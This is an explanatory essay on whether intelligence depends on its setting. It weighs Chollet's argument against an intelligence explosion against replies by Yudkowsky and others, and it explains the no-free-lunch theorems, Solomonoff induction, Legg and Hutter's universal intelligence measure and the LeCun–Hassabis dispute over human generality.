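# Is intelligence situational, and can human brains tell us about superintelligent AI?

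## The argument and the questions it raises

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from dealing with other people to making original discoveries in science. A machine that beats everyone at one task but falls far below people at others does not qualify. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls that kind "savant" AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. In Bostrom's view, companies and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person does (the scientific community, for example, can't hold a real-time conversation).

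In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

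### Chollet's essay

François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, attacked this idea in 2017 in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". (He later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility".) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, answered him the same year. The answer, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), reproduces long passages of the essay, and Chollet's words are quoted here from those passages. His argument about a single superhuman brain comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

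1. **No problem-solver is general.** One can understand a problem-solving algorithm only in relation to a specific problem. Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result about performance across all possible problems, and also to observation: an octopus specialises in being an octopus, and a human in being human.
2. **Minds depend on body, upbringing and culture.** A newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive a few days, because it comes with expectations of hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up outside human culture, on Chollet's account, never develop human intelligence.
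3. **The environment is now the limiting factor.** A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have grown up with no writing and probably one language of fewer than 5,000 words. Modern surroundings offer more, but Chollet sees no sign that they offer more than human brains could use.
4. **People with extreme IQs do not gain proportionate power.** If the brain decided how well someone solves problems, the rare people with scores far outside the normal range would crack problems that others thought unsolvable, and "would take over the world". They don't.
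5. **Conclusion.** Put an AI with a superhuman brain into a human body in the modern world, and it would probably develop no greater capabilities than a smart person of today.

The premises about generality, upbringing and environment together make up the situational claim that intelligence exists only relative to a body, environment, culture and set of problems. On this view, improving the brain alone yields little. Chollet compares trying this to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods at the other end. The bottleneck is some other step, which does not speed up when thinking does and so limits the speed of the whole process.

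The premise about high-IQ people supports a different argument, which can be called the gifted-human argument. It is an inference from the limited achievements of such people to limits on what a superhuman AI could achieve. If a better brain alone brought greater capability in our world, people with exceptional IQs would already show it. They do not, so a better brain alone does not bring greater capability. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the "if" sentence. To accept that sentence for machines, one has to believe that the gap between an ordinary person and a gifted one is a good guide to the much larger gap between a person and something built differently.

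Chollet restated his view more mildly on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the episode *François Chollet*, he allowed that all intelligent systems have "some degree of generality", but held that each remains specialised in one category of problems. He also argued that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together, and cannot be defined without all three. He rejected the idea that it is a property of a brain in isolation, as height is a property of a building.

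The essay also discusses Good's loop of self-improvement. Chollet accepts that such loops exist. His favourite example is science, which feeds technology, which supplies better computers and instruments, which speed up science. But he told Fridman that science consumes exponentially growing resources and still progresses at a steady rate, because each improvement in one part of the system makes another part the bottleneck. This argument is separate from the one about a superhuman brain. A reader could think that a single such brain would be formidable and still doubt that its improvements would compound, or the reverse.

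Chollet and Bostrom also differ over what counts as superhuman. Chollet calls science a superhuman problem-solving system that already exists, and he uses its record to forecast superhuman AI. Bostrom's definition explicitly excludes the scientific community.

### IQ, the g factor and reference classes

An IQ score shows how a person did on a set of mental tests relative to other people. Test makers convert the raw results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, even at the extremes, roughly one person in 30,000 would score above 160.

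So the score is a kind of rank. Someone who scores 150 is not 50% more intelligent than someone who scores 100, and it is unclear what a score could mean for a machine far beyond the human range. In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak expected that an algorithm would soon reach an IQ of 300, "or whatever the maximum possible value is". The qualification is sensible, because a score of 300 is more than thirteen standard deviations above the average, and far too few people have ever lived for any of them to provide a comparison.

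People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. A statistical factor called the g factor, or g, captures this pattern. It accounts for around 40 per cent of the variance in scores on a diverse set of tests, according to *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci*, and hundreds of studies have found much the same since 1904. It also doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that if a large group of people takes two different sets, the two g factors correlate highly. The cause of the pattern is much less clear. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes the view that g measures a real attribute that causes good test performance from the view that g is only a consequence of that performance.

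IQ and g both describe how people differ from one another. A capacity that nearly everyone shares, such as the capacity to learn a language, hardly shows up in either, however much it matters. For the same reason, neither measures how much humans differ in intelligence from chimpanzees, let alone from machines.

A reference class is the set of known cases from which one estimates how a new case will turn out. To estimate how long a new bridge will take to build, one might look at other bridges of that length or at everything the same contractor has built, and the two sets may give very different answers. Chollet uses people with extreme IQs as the reference class for a superhuman AI, and the history of science as the one for self-improvement. Yudkowsky repeatedly uses humans as a chimpanzee would see them. Much of the dispute is over which of these cases resembles the new one.

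### Three questions in one

Chollet's essay runs together three questions that can have different answers.

- Does intelligence depend on its setting? This is a question about what minds need: a body, teachers, tools, problems of a certain kind.
- Are gifted humans a fair sample for machines? This is the reference-class question. It asks whether differences within one species tell us much about differences between that species and something else.
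- Does an engineered system share the brain's limits? Brains have a certain size, speed and lifespan, and they pass on what they know slowly, through speech and writing. Whether a machine has the same limits is a matter of engineering and physics.

Long multiplication shows that human ability can be a poor guide to a machine's ability even when both depend on their setting. People who do it well rely on numerals that somebody invented, a method that somebody taught them and, in most cases, paper. A pocket calculator uses the same numerals, and it needs a battery and a person to press the keys. Suppose a researcher found that the best people alive at mental arithmetic were several times faster than average and had led ordinary lives. Nobody could work out the pocket calculator's speed from that finding, because the device runs on circuits and can easily hold a long row of digits, which people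 struggle to do in their heads.

The example settles nothing about superintelligence, because multiplication is one narrow task. For general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve a wide range of real-world problems, the answers might still be linked. Escaping the brain's limits might also help less than one would think, since a machine that planned a farm a thousand times faster than any farmer would still have to wait for the wheat to grow.

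### Ability and power

A system's ability to solve the problems it meets is different from its power over circumstances, which is how far it can bring about the outcomes it wants. That power depends on money, position, allies and luck, and on whether the system wants power.

Chollet moves from a premise about the power of gifted people to a conclusion about capabilities. The premise is that high intelligence does not by itself bring "proportionally exceptional power over your circumstances". He writes that, if brains were enough, very high-IQ people would "achieve exceptional levels of control over their environment, and solve major outstanding problems", but these are two different tests. A mathematician may settle a famous conjecture and have no say in how her department spends its money, and a person of average ability may inherit a company. If gifted people turn out to hold little power,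 the reason could be that their ability is less exceptional than their scores suggest, that ability does little to bring power, or that many of them would rather do something else. Each explanation would have different implications for a machine.

Chollet himself makes a related distinction between potential and expressed intelligence. In the podcast, he compared many very smart people to Einstein when he was still a patent clerk. He argued that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he would otherwise have stayed a clerk. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a blog post replying to Chollet, Flo Crivello draws the opposite conclusion from the same example. He asks why special relativity came from a man in a Swiss patent office when so many others had tenure, more time and better company. He argues that the circumstances were there for all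 of them, so the scarce thing was the brain. I think one biography cannot decide between these readings, because Einstein had both the brain and the problem.

Crivello's post also shows the effect of merging the two ideas in one definition. He writes that if intelligence means the ability to control one's environment, then 99 per cent of it depends on the century of one's birth and less than 1 per cent on IQ, though he uses these figures loosely and does not claim to have measured them. This largely agrees with Chollet, but Crivello makes an exception for people at the frontier of knowledge, who change what later generations can do. He thinks brains are the bottleneck there.

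### Who has taken which side

Yudkowsky knows of no major technical writer in the field, himself and Bostrom included, who claims that problem-solving can happen independently of its situation. He disagrees with Chollet about what follows from this. He thinks that variation among humans does not limit what other minds could do, and that engineered hardware need not share the brain's constraints. He tests Chollet's arguments one by one and does not try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, so even if his reply succeeded completely, it would not prove Good's prediction.

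The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, countered the premise about high-IQ people by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Barak, who takes a middle position, agrees with Chollet that the individuals who changed history typically did not do it by intelligence alone. But he thinks that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientific advances provide tools for further research, and that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours.

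Yudkowsky (2013) had already laid out the positions on the narrower question of self-improvement along a scale. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For a mind that improves itself, *k* is roughly the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to. In the simplest version, one initial unit leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … units. If *k* is 0.5, the total never exceeds two, however many rounds go by. If *k* is above one, the total grows without limit, at a rate that depends on the size of *k* and the length of a round.

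Yudkowsky calls the case below one a "fizzle", the case slightly above one a "combustion" and the case well above one, with short rounds, an "explosion". He defends the explosion. He attributes the combustion view, without having confirmed it, to the economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to raise growth across the whole economy rather than inside one machine. Chollet describes science as needing exponentially more input for steady output. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument for the fizzle, though Chollet expects progress to continue at its present pace rather than peter out.

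Specialists were also divided when the essay came out. In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29 per cent thought the intelligence explosion argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent put the chances at about even, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

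## What theorems say about solving problems in every environment

Chollet's first premise, that no problem-solver is general, rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem. If the theorem did prove this, the rest of the dispute would hardly matter, because no amount of engineering could produce a general problem-solver.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied searches in which a program can learn about a problem only by trying candidate solutions. For example, an engineer might have a million possible engine designs and a simulator that returns the cost of one design at a time. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next design based on the designs already tried and their costs. One rule might try designs similar to the cheapest one found so far, and another might pick designs at random.

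Let $f$ be the function that assigns a cost to each candidate. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, Wolpert and Macready proved that

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $m$ is the number of candidates tried, $d_m^y$ is the list of costs found, in order, and $P$ is the probability that the algorithm produces that list when the problem is $f$. The sum runs over every possible function, each counted once. Because the two sides are equal for every list, the algorithms have the same average score on any measure that depends only on the costs found, such as the lowest cost after a hundred tries. A careful search therefore does no better on average than a random one, and moving toward lower costs works no better than moving toward higher ones.

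The proof assumes finite sets of candidates and costs, which is no great restriction on a digital computer. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct candidates, so going back to one already tried doesn't count against an algorithm, and they ignore computing time. The assumption that matters for Chollet's argument is that all possible problems are equally likely, which the proof builds in by counting every function once in its sum.

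For example, suppose each of three positions holds a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are eight possible functions, from 000 to 111. Whichever position a search tries first, four of the eight have a 1 there. If the search finds a 0, four functions remain, and two of them have a 1 at whichever position it tries next. If that is also a 0, two functions remain, and one has a 1 at the last position. So every search succeeds on the first look in four cases, on the second in two, and on the third in one, and fails on 000. No rule for choosing the next position can improve on this, because a 0 in one position gives no information about the others.

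If we keep only the functions that never decrease from left to right, four remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Many real quantities behave like this. For example, a leaking pipe usually goes on leaking until somebody mends it. If the positions are three dates and a 1 means that the pipe is leaking, the last date is the best one to check for a leak.

| Position tried first | Finds a 1 at once, all eight functions | Non-decreasing functions only | The other four (010, 100, 101, 110) |
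|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Middle | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Last | 4 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Starting at the last position helps on the non-decreasing functions and hurts exactly as much on the other four. The theorem shows that gains and losses cancel out in this way for problems of any size. If those four functions never come up, starting at the last position doesn't have this disadvantage.

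### Which sets of problems the theorem covers

The proof does not need to assume that all functions are equally likely. If the only possible functions are the three with a single 1 (001, 010 and 100), and these are equally likely, any first look has a one in three chance of success, and still no search order is better than another. Wolpert and Macready noted that their result also holds when the sum covers only the rearrangements of a fixed set of function values. Later work showed that, for equally likely functions, the result holds if and only if the set of functions is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the values of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. The set of non-decreasing functions is not closed under permutation, because shuffling 001 can give 010.

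Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for Which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (2003), proved that sets closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible sets. With three positions, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed under permutation, and with four positions, 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint also argued that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. In most practical problems, some neighbouring candidates have similar values, and shuffling the values would destroy that pattern.

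We need evidence about real data to tell which set we face in the world, because counting sets cannot show this. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most strings have no such program, because there are far more strings than short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Yet file compression shortens ordinary photographs, recordings and texts by far more than ten bits.

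Micah Goldblum and colleagues built on this contrast in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that real problems mostly produce data of low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward such data. In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress data from apparently unrelated fields, and language models tended to generate simple sequences even before training. These results are evidence against the idea that each field needs its own specially built learner, but not evidence that one learner is best everywhere.

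Chollet correctly paraphrases the theorem as saying that no algorithm outperforms chance across all possible problems. But his conclusion that there is no general intelligence follows only if "general" means "across all possible problems, equally weighted". Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI quotes, called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it for limits on AI was "not a promising sign". There is a simple reason to agree with him, which is that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Averaged over all possible problems, a human does no better than random guessing. People do find water, cures and programming errors more often than random guessing would, so the problems they face can't be an even sample of all possible problems. Whatever allows humans to beat chance in the actual world might allow a machine to beat humans there, and the theorem doesn't limit by how much.

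Wolpert and Macready accepted that no practitioner faces all problems with equal probability. But they pointed out that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm, since somebody has to know the structure and build it in. In their geometric picture, an algorithm does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it faces. So every successful problem-solver relies on assumptions about its world, and Chollet is right about this part of the situational claim.

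The assumptions can be loose, though. Suppose the searcher knows only that the values in the three positions either never decrease or never increase, and that the two are equally likely. Every position then has a one in two chance of holding a 1, so this knowledge doesn't help the searcher choose where to start. But a searcher who finds a 0 in the first position has learned something about the direction, and should try the last position next, where the chance of a 1 is one in two, rather than the middle, where it is one in four. The question behind Yudkowsky's main reply to this part of the essay is how far a solver can get with loose assumptions and learning.

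### From a fixed guess to Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, considers prediction rather than search. The task is to give a probability that the next coin flip in a series will be heads. He describes four predictors, each handling a wider range of environments than the one before.

**A fixed guess** gives heads a 73 per cent probability on every round. It is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, with each flip independent of the others. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the prediction still never changes from 73 per cent.

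**Laplace's rule of succession.** After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

The rule follows from treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely at the start. Before any flips, it gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6, not zero. After 73 heads and 27 tails, it gives heads 74/102, or about 72.5 per cent, which is very close to the probability used by the predictor that was given the coin's bias in advance. If the first hundred flips include only seven heads, it gives heads 8/102, or about 8 per cent.

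After the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT, which has four heads and eight tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/14 chance, or about 36 per cent, that the next flip is heads. A person sees the repeating pattern and is nearly certain of heads. The rule uses only the counts of heads and tails, so it cannot learn that their order matters, however many flips it is given.

**Solomonoff induction**, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, considers every sequence that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. As data comes in, it drops the programs that have made wrong predictions. It can therefore learn any pattern whose program is much shorter than the data it has seen, including patterns that no human would notice. It is a theoretical ideal that no computer can carry out exactly.

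Prediction has a counterpart to the no-free-lunch result, because a predictor can give one sequence more probability only by giving others less. But a large gain on one sequence may require only small losses on others. Ten flips have 1,024 possible sequences, and a predictor that always gives heads a 50 per cent chance assigns each of them 1/1,024. Laplace's rule gives ten heads in a row 1/11, which is 93 times as much. The extra probability comes mainly from sequences with about as many heads as tails. Even in the worst case, five of each, Laplace's rule gives a particular sequence 1/2,772, which is more than a third of what the 50 per cent predictor gives it. Wolpert and Macready allowed for something similar in search, where one algorithm may beat another by a lot on a few problems and lose to it by a little on many. Their theorem makes the algorithms' average performance equal but does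 not determine the size of individual wins and losses.

Yudkowsky answers Chollet's first premise by arguing that some problems are more general than others. For example, finding the simple computation behind a sequence includes finding the frequency of heads in a series of coin flips as a special case. One problem can therefore be more general than another without covering every conceivable universe. This also explains his remark that people can function on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them to live there. The Moon has no air, but an electron still has the same charge tomorrow as today, and learning from experience still works. Humans, like any other learner, would fail in a universe where the past had no bearing on the future.

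A predictor can be "specialised" because its guess is fixed or because it starts with a strong expectation that it can revise. Suppose a version of Laplace's rule starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first prediction is 73 per cent heads, the same as the fixed guess. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the fixed guess is still 73 per cent, while the biased learner's prediction is down to about 13 per cent and still falling. We therefore can't tell from a mind's strong initial expectations which of these predictors it resembles. Yudkowsky uses this example to discuss the human brain's control of the body, and he leaves open which case applies there.

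The examples show that it is possible to predict sequences better than humans do, but not how useful the improvement would be. On a fair coin, the best any predictor can do is say 50 per cent, so Solomonoff induction has no advantage over a child who says the same. On the 73 per cent coin, Laplace's rule captures nearly everything there is to know within a few hundred flips. A better predictor gains only where there is a pattern that the weaker one has missed. Whether disease, markets or materials contain many such patterns is an empirical question that coin flips can't answer. Prediction is also easier than action in an important way, because a forecaster gets to see the next flip whatever he forecasts.

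### A score over all environments

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to measure general ability with a single number. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave each part of the sentence a mathematical form.

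An agent, in this framework, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that receives actions and returns observations together with a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. A chess game can be an environment in which winning brings the reward, and so can a maze or a stock market. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, and they require the total reward in each to be at most 1. Their measure, universal intelligence, is

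$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit description.

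The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a standard test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of $k$, but it continues with 58, so the four numbers alone don't determine the next one. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler, and test-makers mark it as correct for the same reason.

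Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in one environment, which has little weight because it is fairly complex, and almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. They decline to guess a human's score, but suggest it might be "not that high" compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain processes information from human senses.

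Some critics argued that no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that these theorems do not apply to their measure of intelligence, because it does not weight all environments equally. They acknowledged that a more general theorem of this kind might limit every agent that a computer can run, but they knew of none.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but if the formula measured general ability without reference to any particular setting, AIXI would be a mathematical example of what Chollet says cannot exist.

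### How the reference machine changes the score

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a statistics package may take several pages in a language for controlling washing machines. Defining $K$ therefore requires choosing a reference machine, a universal computer on which all the programs run. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, which adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length. For the same reason, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes to Solomonoff's predictions.

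In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

In one construction, Leike and Hutter use an environment with a single decision. An agent whose first action is A receives full reward for ever, and one whose first action is B receives nothing. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight and divides the rest among all the others, which is legitimate because every computable environment still has some weight. An agent that starts with A then scores above 0.999, even if it can do nothing else. An agent that starts with B scores below 0.001, however well it does everywhere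 else, and no agent scores in between. By attaching the penalty to whatever action AIXI would take first, they can put the supposedly perfect agent near the bottom of the scale. They also proved that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter found a related problem inside the agent, which is harder to dismiss as a rigged test. AIXI can be made to stick to any fixed behaviour, such as always turning left, if it is built on a reference machine that gives a high weight to one particular environment. That environment looks just like the ordinary ones as long as the agent turns left, but withholds all reward for ever once it turns right. AIXI calculates that turning right is too risky, so it keeps turning left and never finds out that the danger does not exist. More experience doesn't help,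 because everything it sees on the left would look the same whether or not the danger was real. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior (a prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, before any evidence).

In their example, the task is to predict a string of bits, and the prescribed behaviour gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third of them right, while random guessing gets about half. This problem disappears if AIXI maximises only the next reward, because threats about the distant future then can't affect its choice.

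Leike and Hutter would like to exclude such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found an acceptable definition of "natural". One idea is to accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This test also lets in some bad cases. For example, a dogmatic machine can keep AIXI to a prescribed behaviour as long as AIXI expects that behaviour to earn at least a thousandth of the maximum reward. Programs for the standard machine need only about ten extra bits to run on this one. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the behaviour, but that can be as short as "always turn left". In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable set of probabilities over all universal machines, based on how easily each one imitates the others, and found that none exists.

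This proof is the best formal support for the situational claim because it contradicts the view that enough raw intelligence must succeed in any setting. AIXI has unlimited computing power and perfect reasoning, yet it can still do worse than a coin toss if its starting assumptions don't fit the world it is in. The result is much like a mathematical version of Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus's body.

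The result has limits that matter for Chollet's conclusion, though. AIXI fails because it stops exploring. Leike and Hutter point out that adding a rule for exploration partly solves the problem, and that one agent with such a rule comes to perform optimally, on a long-run average, whatever the reference machine. But that agent must sometimes take actions it has good reason to consider dangerous, and some mistakes are permanent. A powerful reasoner therefore needs its surroundings to provide reasonable starting assumptions and a safe way to test them. Engineers can supply much of both, through data about the actual world and simulators in which a crash does no damage. So a powerful reasoner does depend on its setting, but nothing about that dependence puts the limit near human ability.

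The choice of reference machine also affects only the weights given to environments. An agent's expected reward in any one environment is the same whichever machine we choose. But we can't drop the weights and rank one agent above another for doing at least as well in every environment and better in some, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does this. For any two agents that behave differently, they can construct an environment that rewards one and punishes the other. These environments are constructed for the proof, though, and a system could be superintelligent without doing well in an environment that punishes it forever for one arbitrary choice.

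*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different objection to the measure. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters. An environment with a description this short may still be hard to master, but the rules of a hospital or a parliament would surely take more than that to describe. Two agents could have nearly identical scores and differ enormously in how well they run either, so even with an agreed reference machine, we could infer little from the scores about what a superhuman AI could do in human affairs.

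### Are humans general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who teaches at New York University, holds that human intelligence is not general. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", and Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. Two months later, LeCun argued his side at greater length in a paper he co-wrote, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

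They claim that evolution tuned humans for survival in the physical world, and that people mistake the resulting skills for generality because they can't see the skills they lack. Their main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He plays about as well as a human can learn to play, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They add that some animals find their way by echolocation, which people can't do at a high level.

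Hassabis and Musk, by contrast, argue that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine (an abstract model of a computer) is, so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They use "universal intelligence" to mean acting well in all computable environments, and they take general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to mean being able to adapt to any computable task. They think humans can do neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they doubt, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

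Much of this disagreement is about what words mean. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, recalls a similar confusion over "probability". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found that some scholars used the word for the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and others for how often something happens in the long run. They criticised one another's definitions without noticing that they were defining different things. Carnap advised deciding which everyday idea to make precise before judging a definition of it. Here, the two sides could both be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can learn with the resources it has.

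Neither Turing equivalence nor the vast number of possible problems helps much in comparing humans with machines. Being equivalent to a Turing machine roughly means that a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand. At one step a second, a billion steps would take almost 32 years without sleep, while an ordinary processor needs about a second. A cheap laptop is also general in this sense if it can keep getting more memory, and nobody takes that as proof of intelligence. Counting all possible problems has the opposite defect, because it makes everything look narrow. With only ten yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible functions, a number with 309 digits. No brain or computer will ever work through more than a tiny fraction of them, but nearly all are tables of answers without any pattern, which nobody needs.

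The Carlsen example is more informative because it compares a human with something that exists. It shows, without any theory of generality, that the best human performance in a field can be far from the best possible performance. This supports Chollet's premise that humans are specialised, but it weakens his conclusion. If human abilities reflect what humans happened to need as they evolved, the most capable humans are a poor guide to what a different design could do. LeCun and his co-authors draw that inference, and they want AI researchers to stop using human performance as the target because it is too low and too narrow.

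Goldfeder and colleagues do predict that specialized machines will outperform general ones. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, then restate it as an argument about resources. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none for each. That may be sensible economics, but Wolpert and Macready didn't prove it, since their theorem doesn't account for the resources that computing uses. The resource argument also assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the next. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share some structure, and can harm it when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger for a given set of tasks.

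They expect that an AI which folds both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at folding proteins. A fair test would give two systems the same training budget, train one on proteins alone and the other more broadly, and compare how well they fold proteins. If broad training helped with proteins, the prediction would fail. But the paper also allows that the broad system may catch up if it develops specialised parts inside itself. Unless someone says in advance how to recognise such parts, almost any success by a broad system could count as specialisation.

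Hassabis's position can also be tested if it does not assume unlimited time and memory. If the brain's way of learning is extremely general in practice, people should be able to become competent in fields far from anything evolution prepared them for, with training of ordinary length. They clearly can in some cases, such as algebra and flying aeroplanes. But most people make little progress without tools at memorising long strings of random digits or seeing patterns in data with hundreds of dimensions. This mixed record fits a learner with strong but adjustable starting assumptions, like the biased version of Laplace's rule, better than it fits either slogan.

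Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of general intelligence. A system with it could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns, which is close to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, based on learning efficiency. Their paper starts from Chollet's view that human intelligence is specialised, but its goal is what most people would call superhuman AI, and they see no obstacle to it in principle. LeCun and Hassabis disagree about what to call human intelligence and perhaps about how to build something better, but neither position implies that machines will stop near the human level.

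Measuring the speed of learning does not remove the problem that Leike and Hutter found. A system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, so its overall speed depends on how much each counts. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the test to tasks that have "utility", but they leave others to define it. Any definition would have to weight the tasks, as the reference machine weights environments, and two reasonable people could choose different weights and rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

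## Whether intelligence is one quantity, and whether humans are near its limit

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Its proposed measure leaves the choice of weights to whoever does the measuring.

Chollet measured learning rather than skill because developers can make a program more skilled without making it better at learning, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. He imagines a program that stores situations from a video game with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it would play that game well but be useless at any other. Chollet thought the AI systems of 2019 were not far from this. OpenAI Five, which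 played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

### How the 2019 definition works

The definition applies to a scope, a set of tasks with a value attached to each. Chollet would give high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to the rest, and he accepts that this is subjective.

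The other parts use Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that the shortest program able to do a certain task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

- Prior knowledge is the share of those bits that the learner's starting state already supplies. A learner that starts with 200 of them has priors of 0.2. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task adds nothing.
- Experience is the relevant new information that practice offers, as a share of the same 1,000 bits. An example that the learner has absorbed adds nothing when it comes round again, but an example that it failed to absorb counts a second time.
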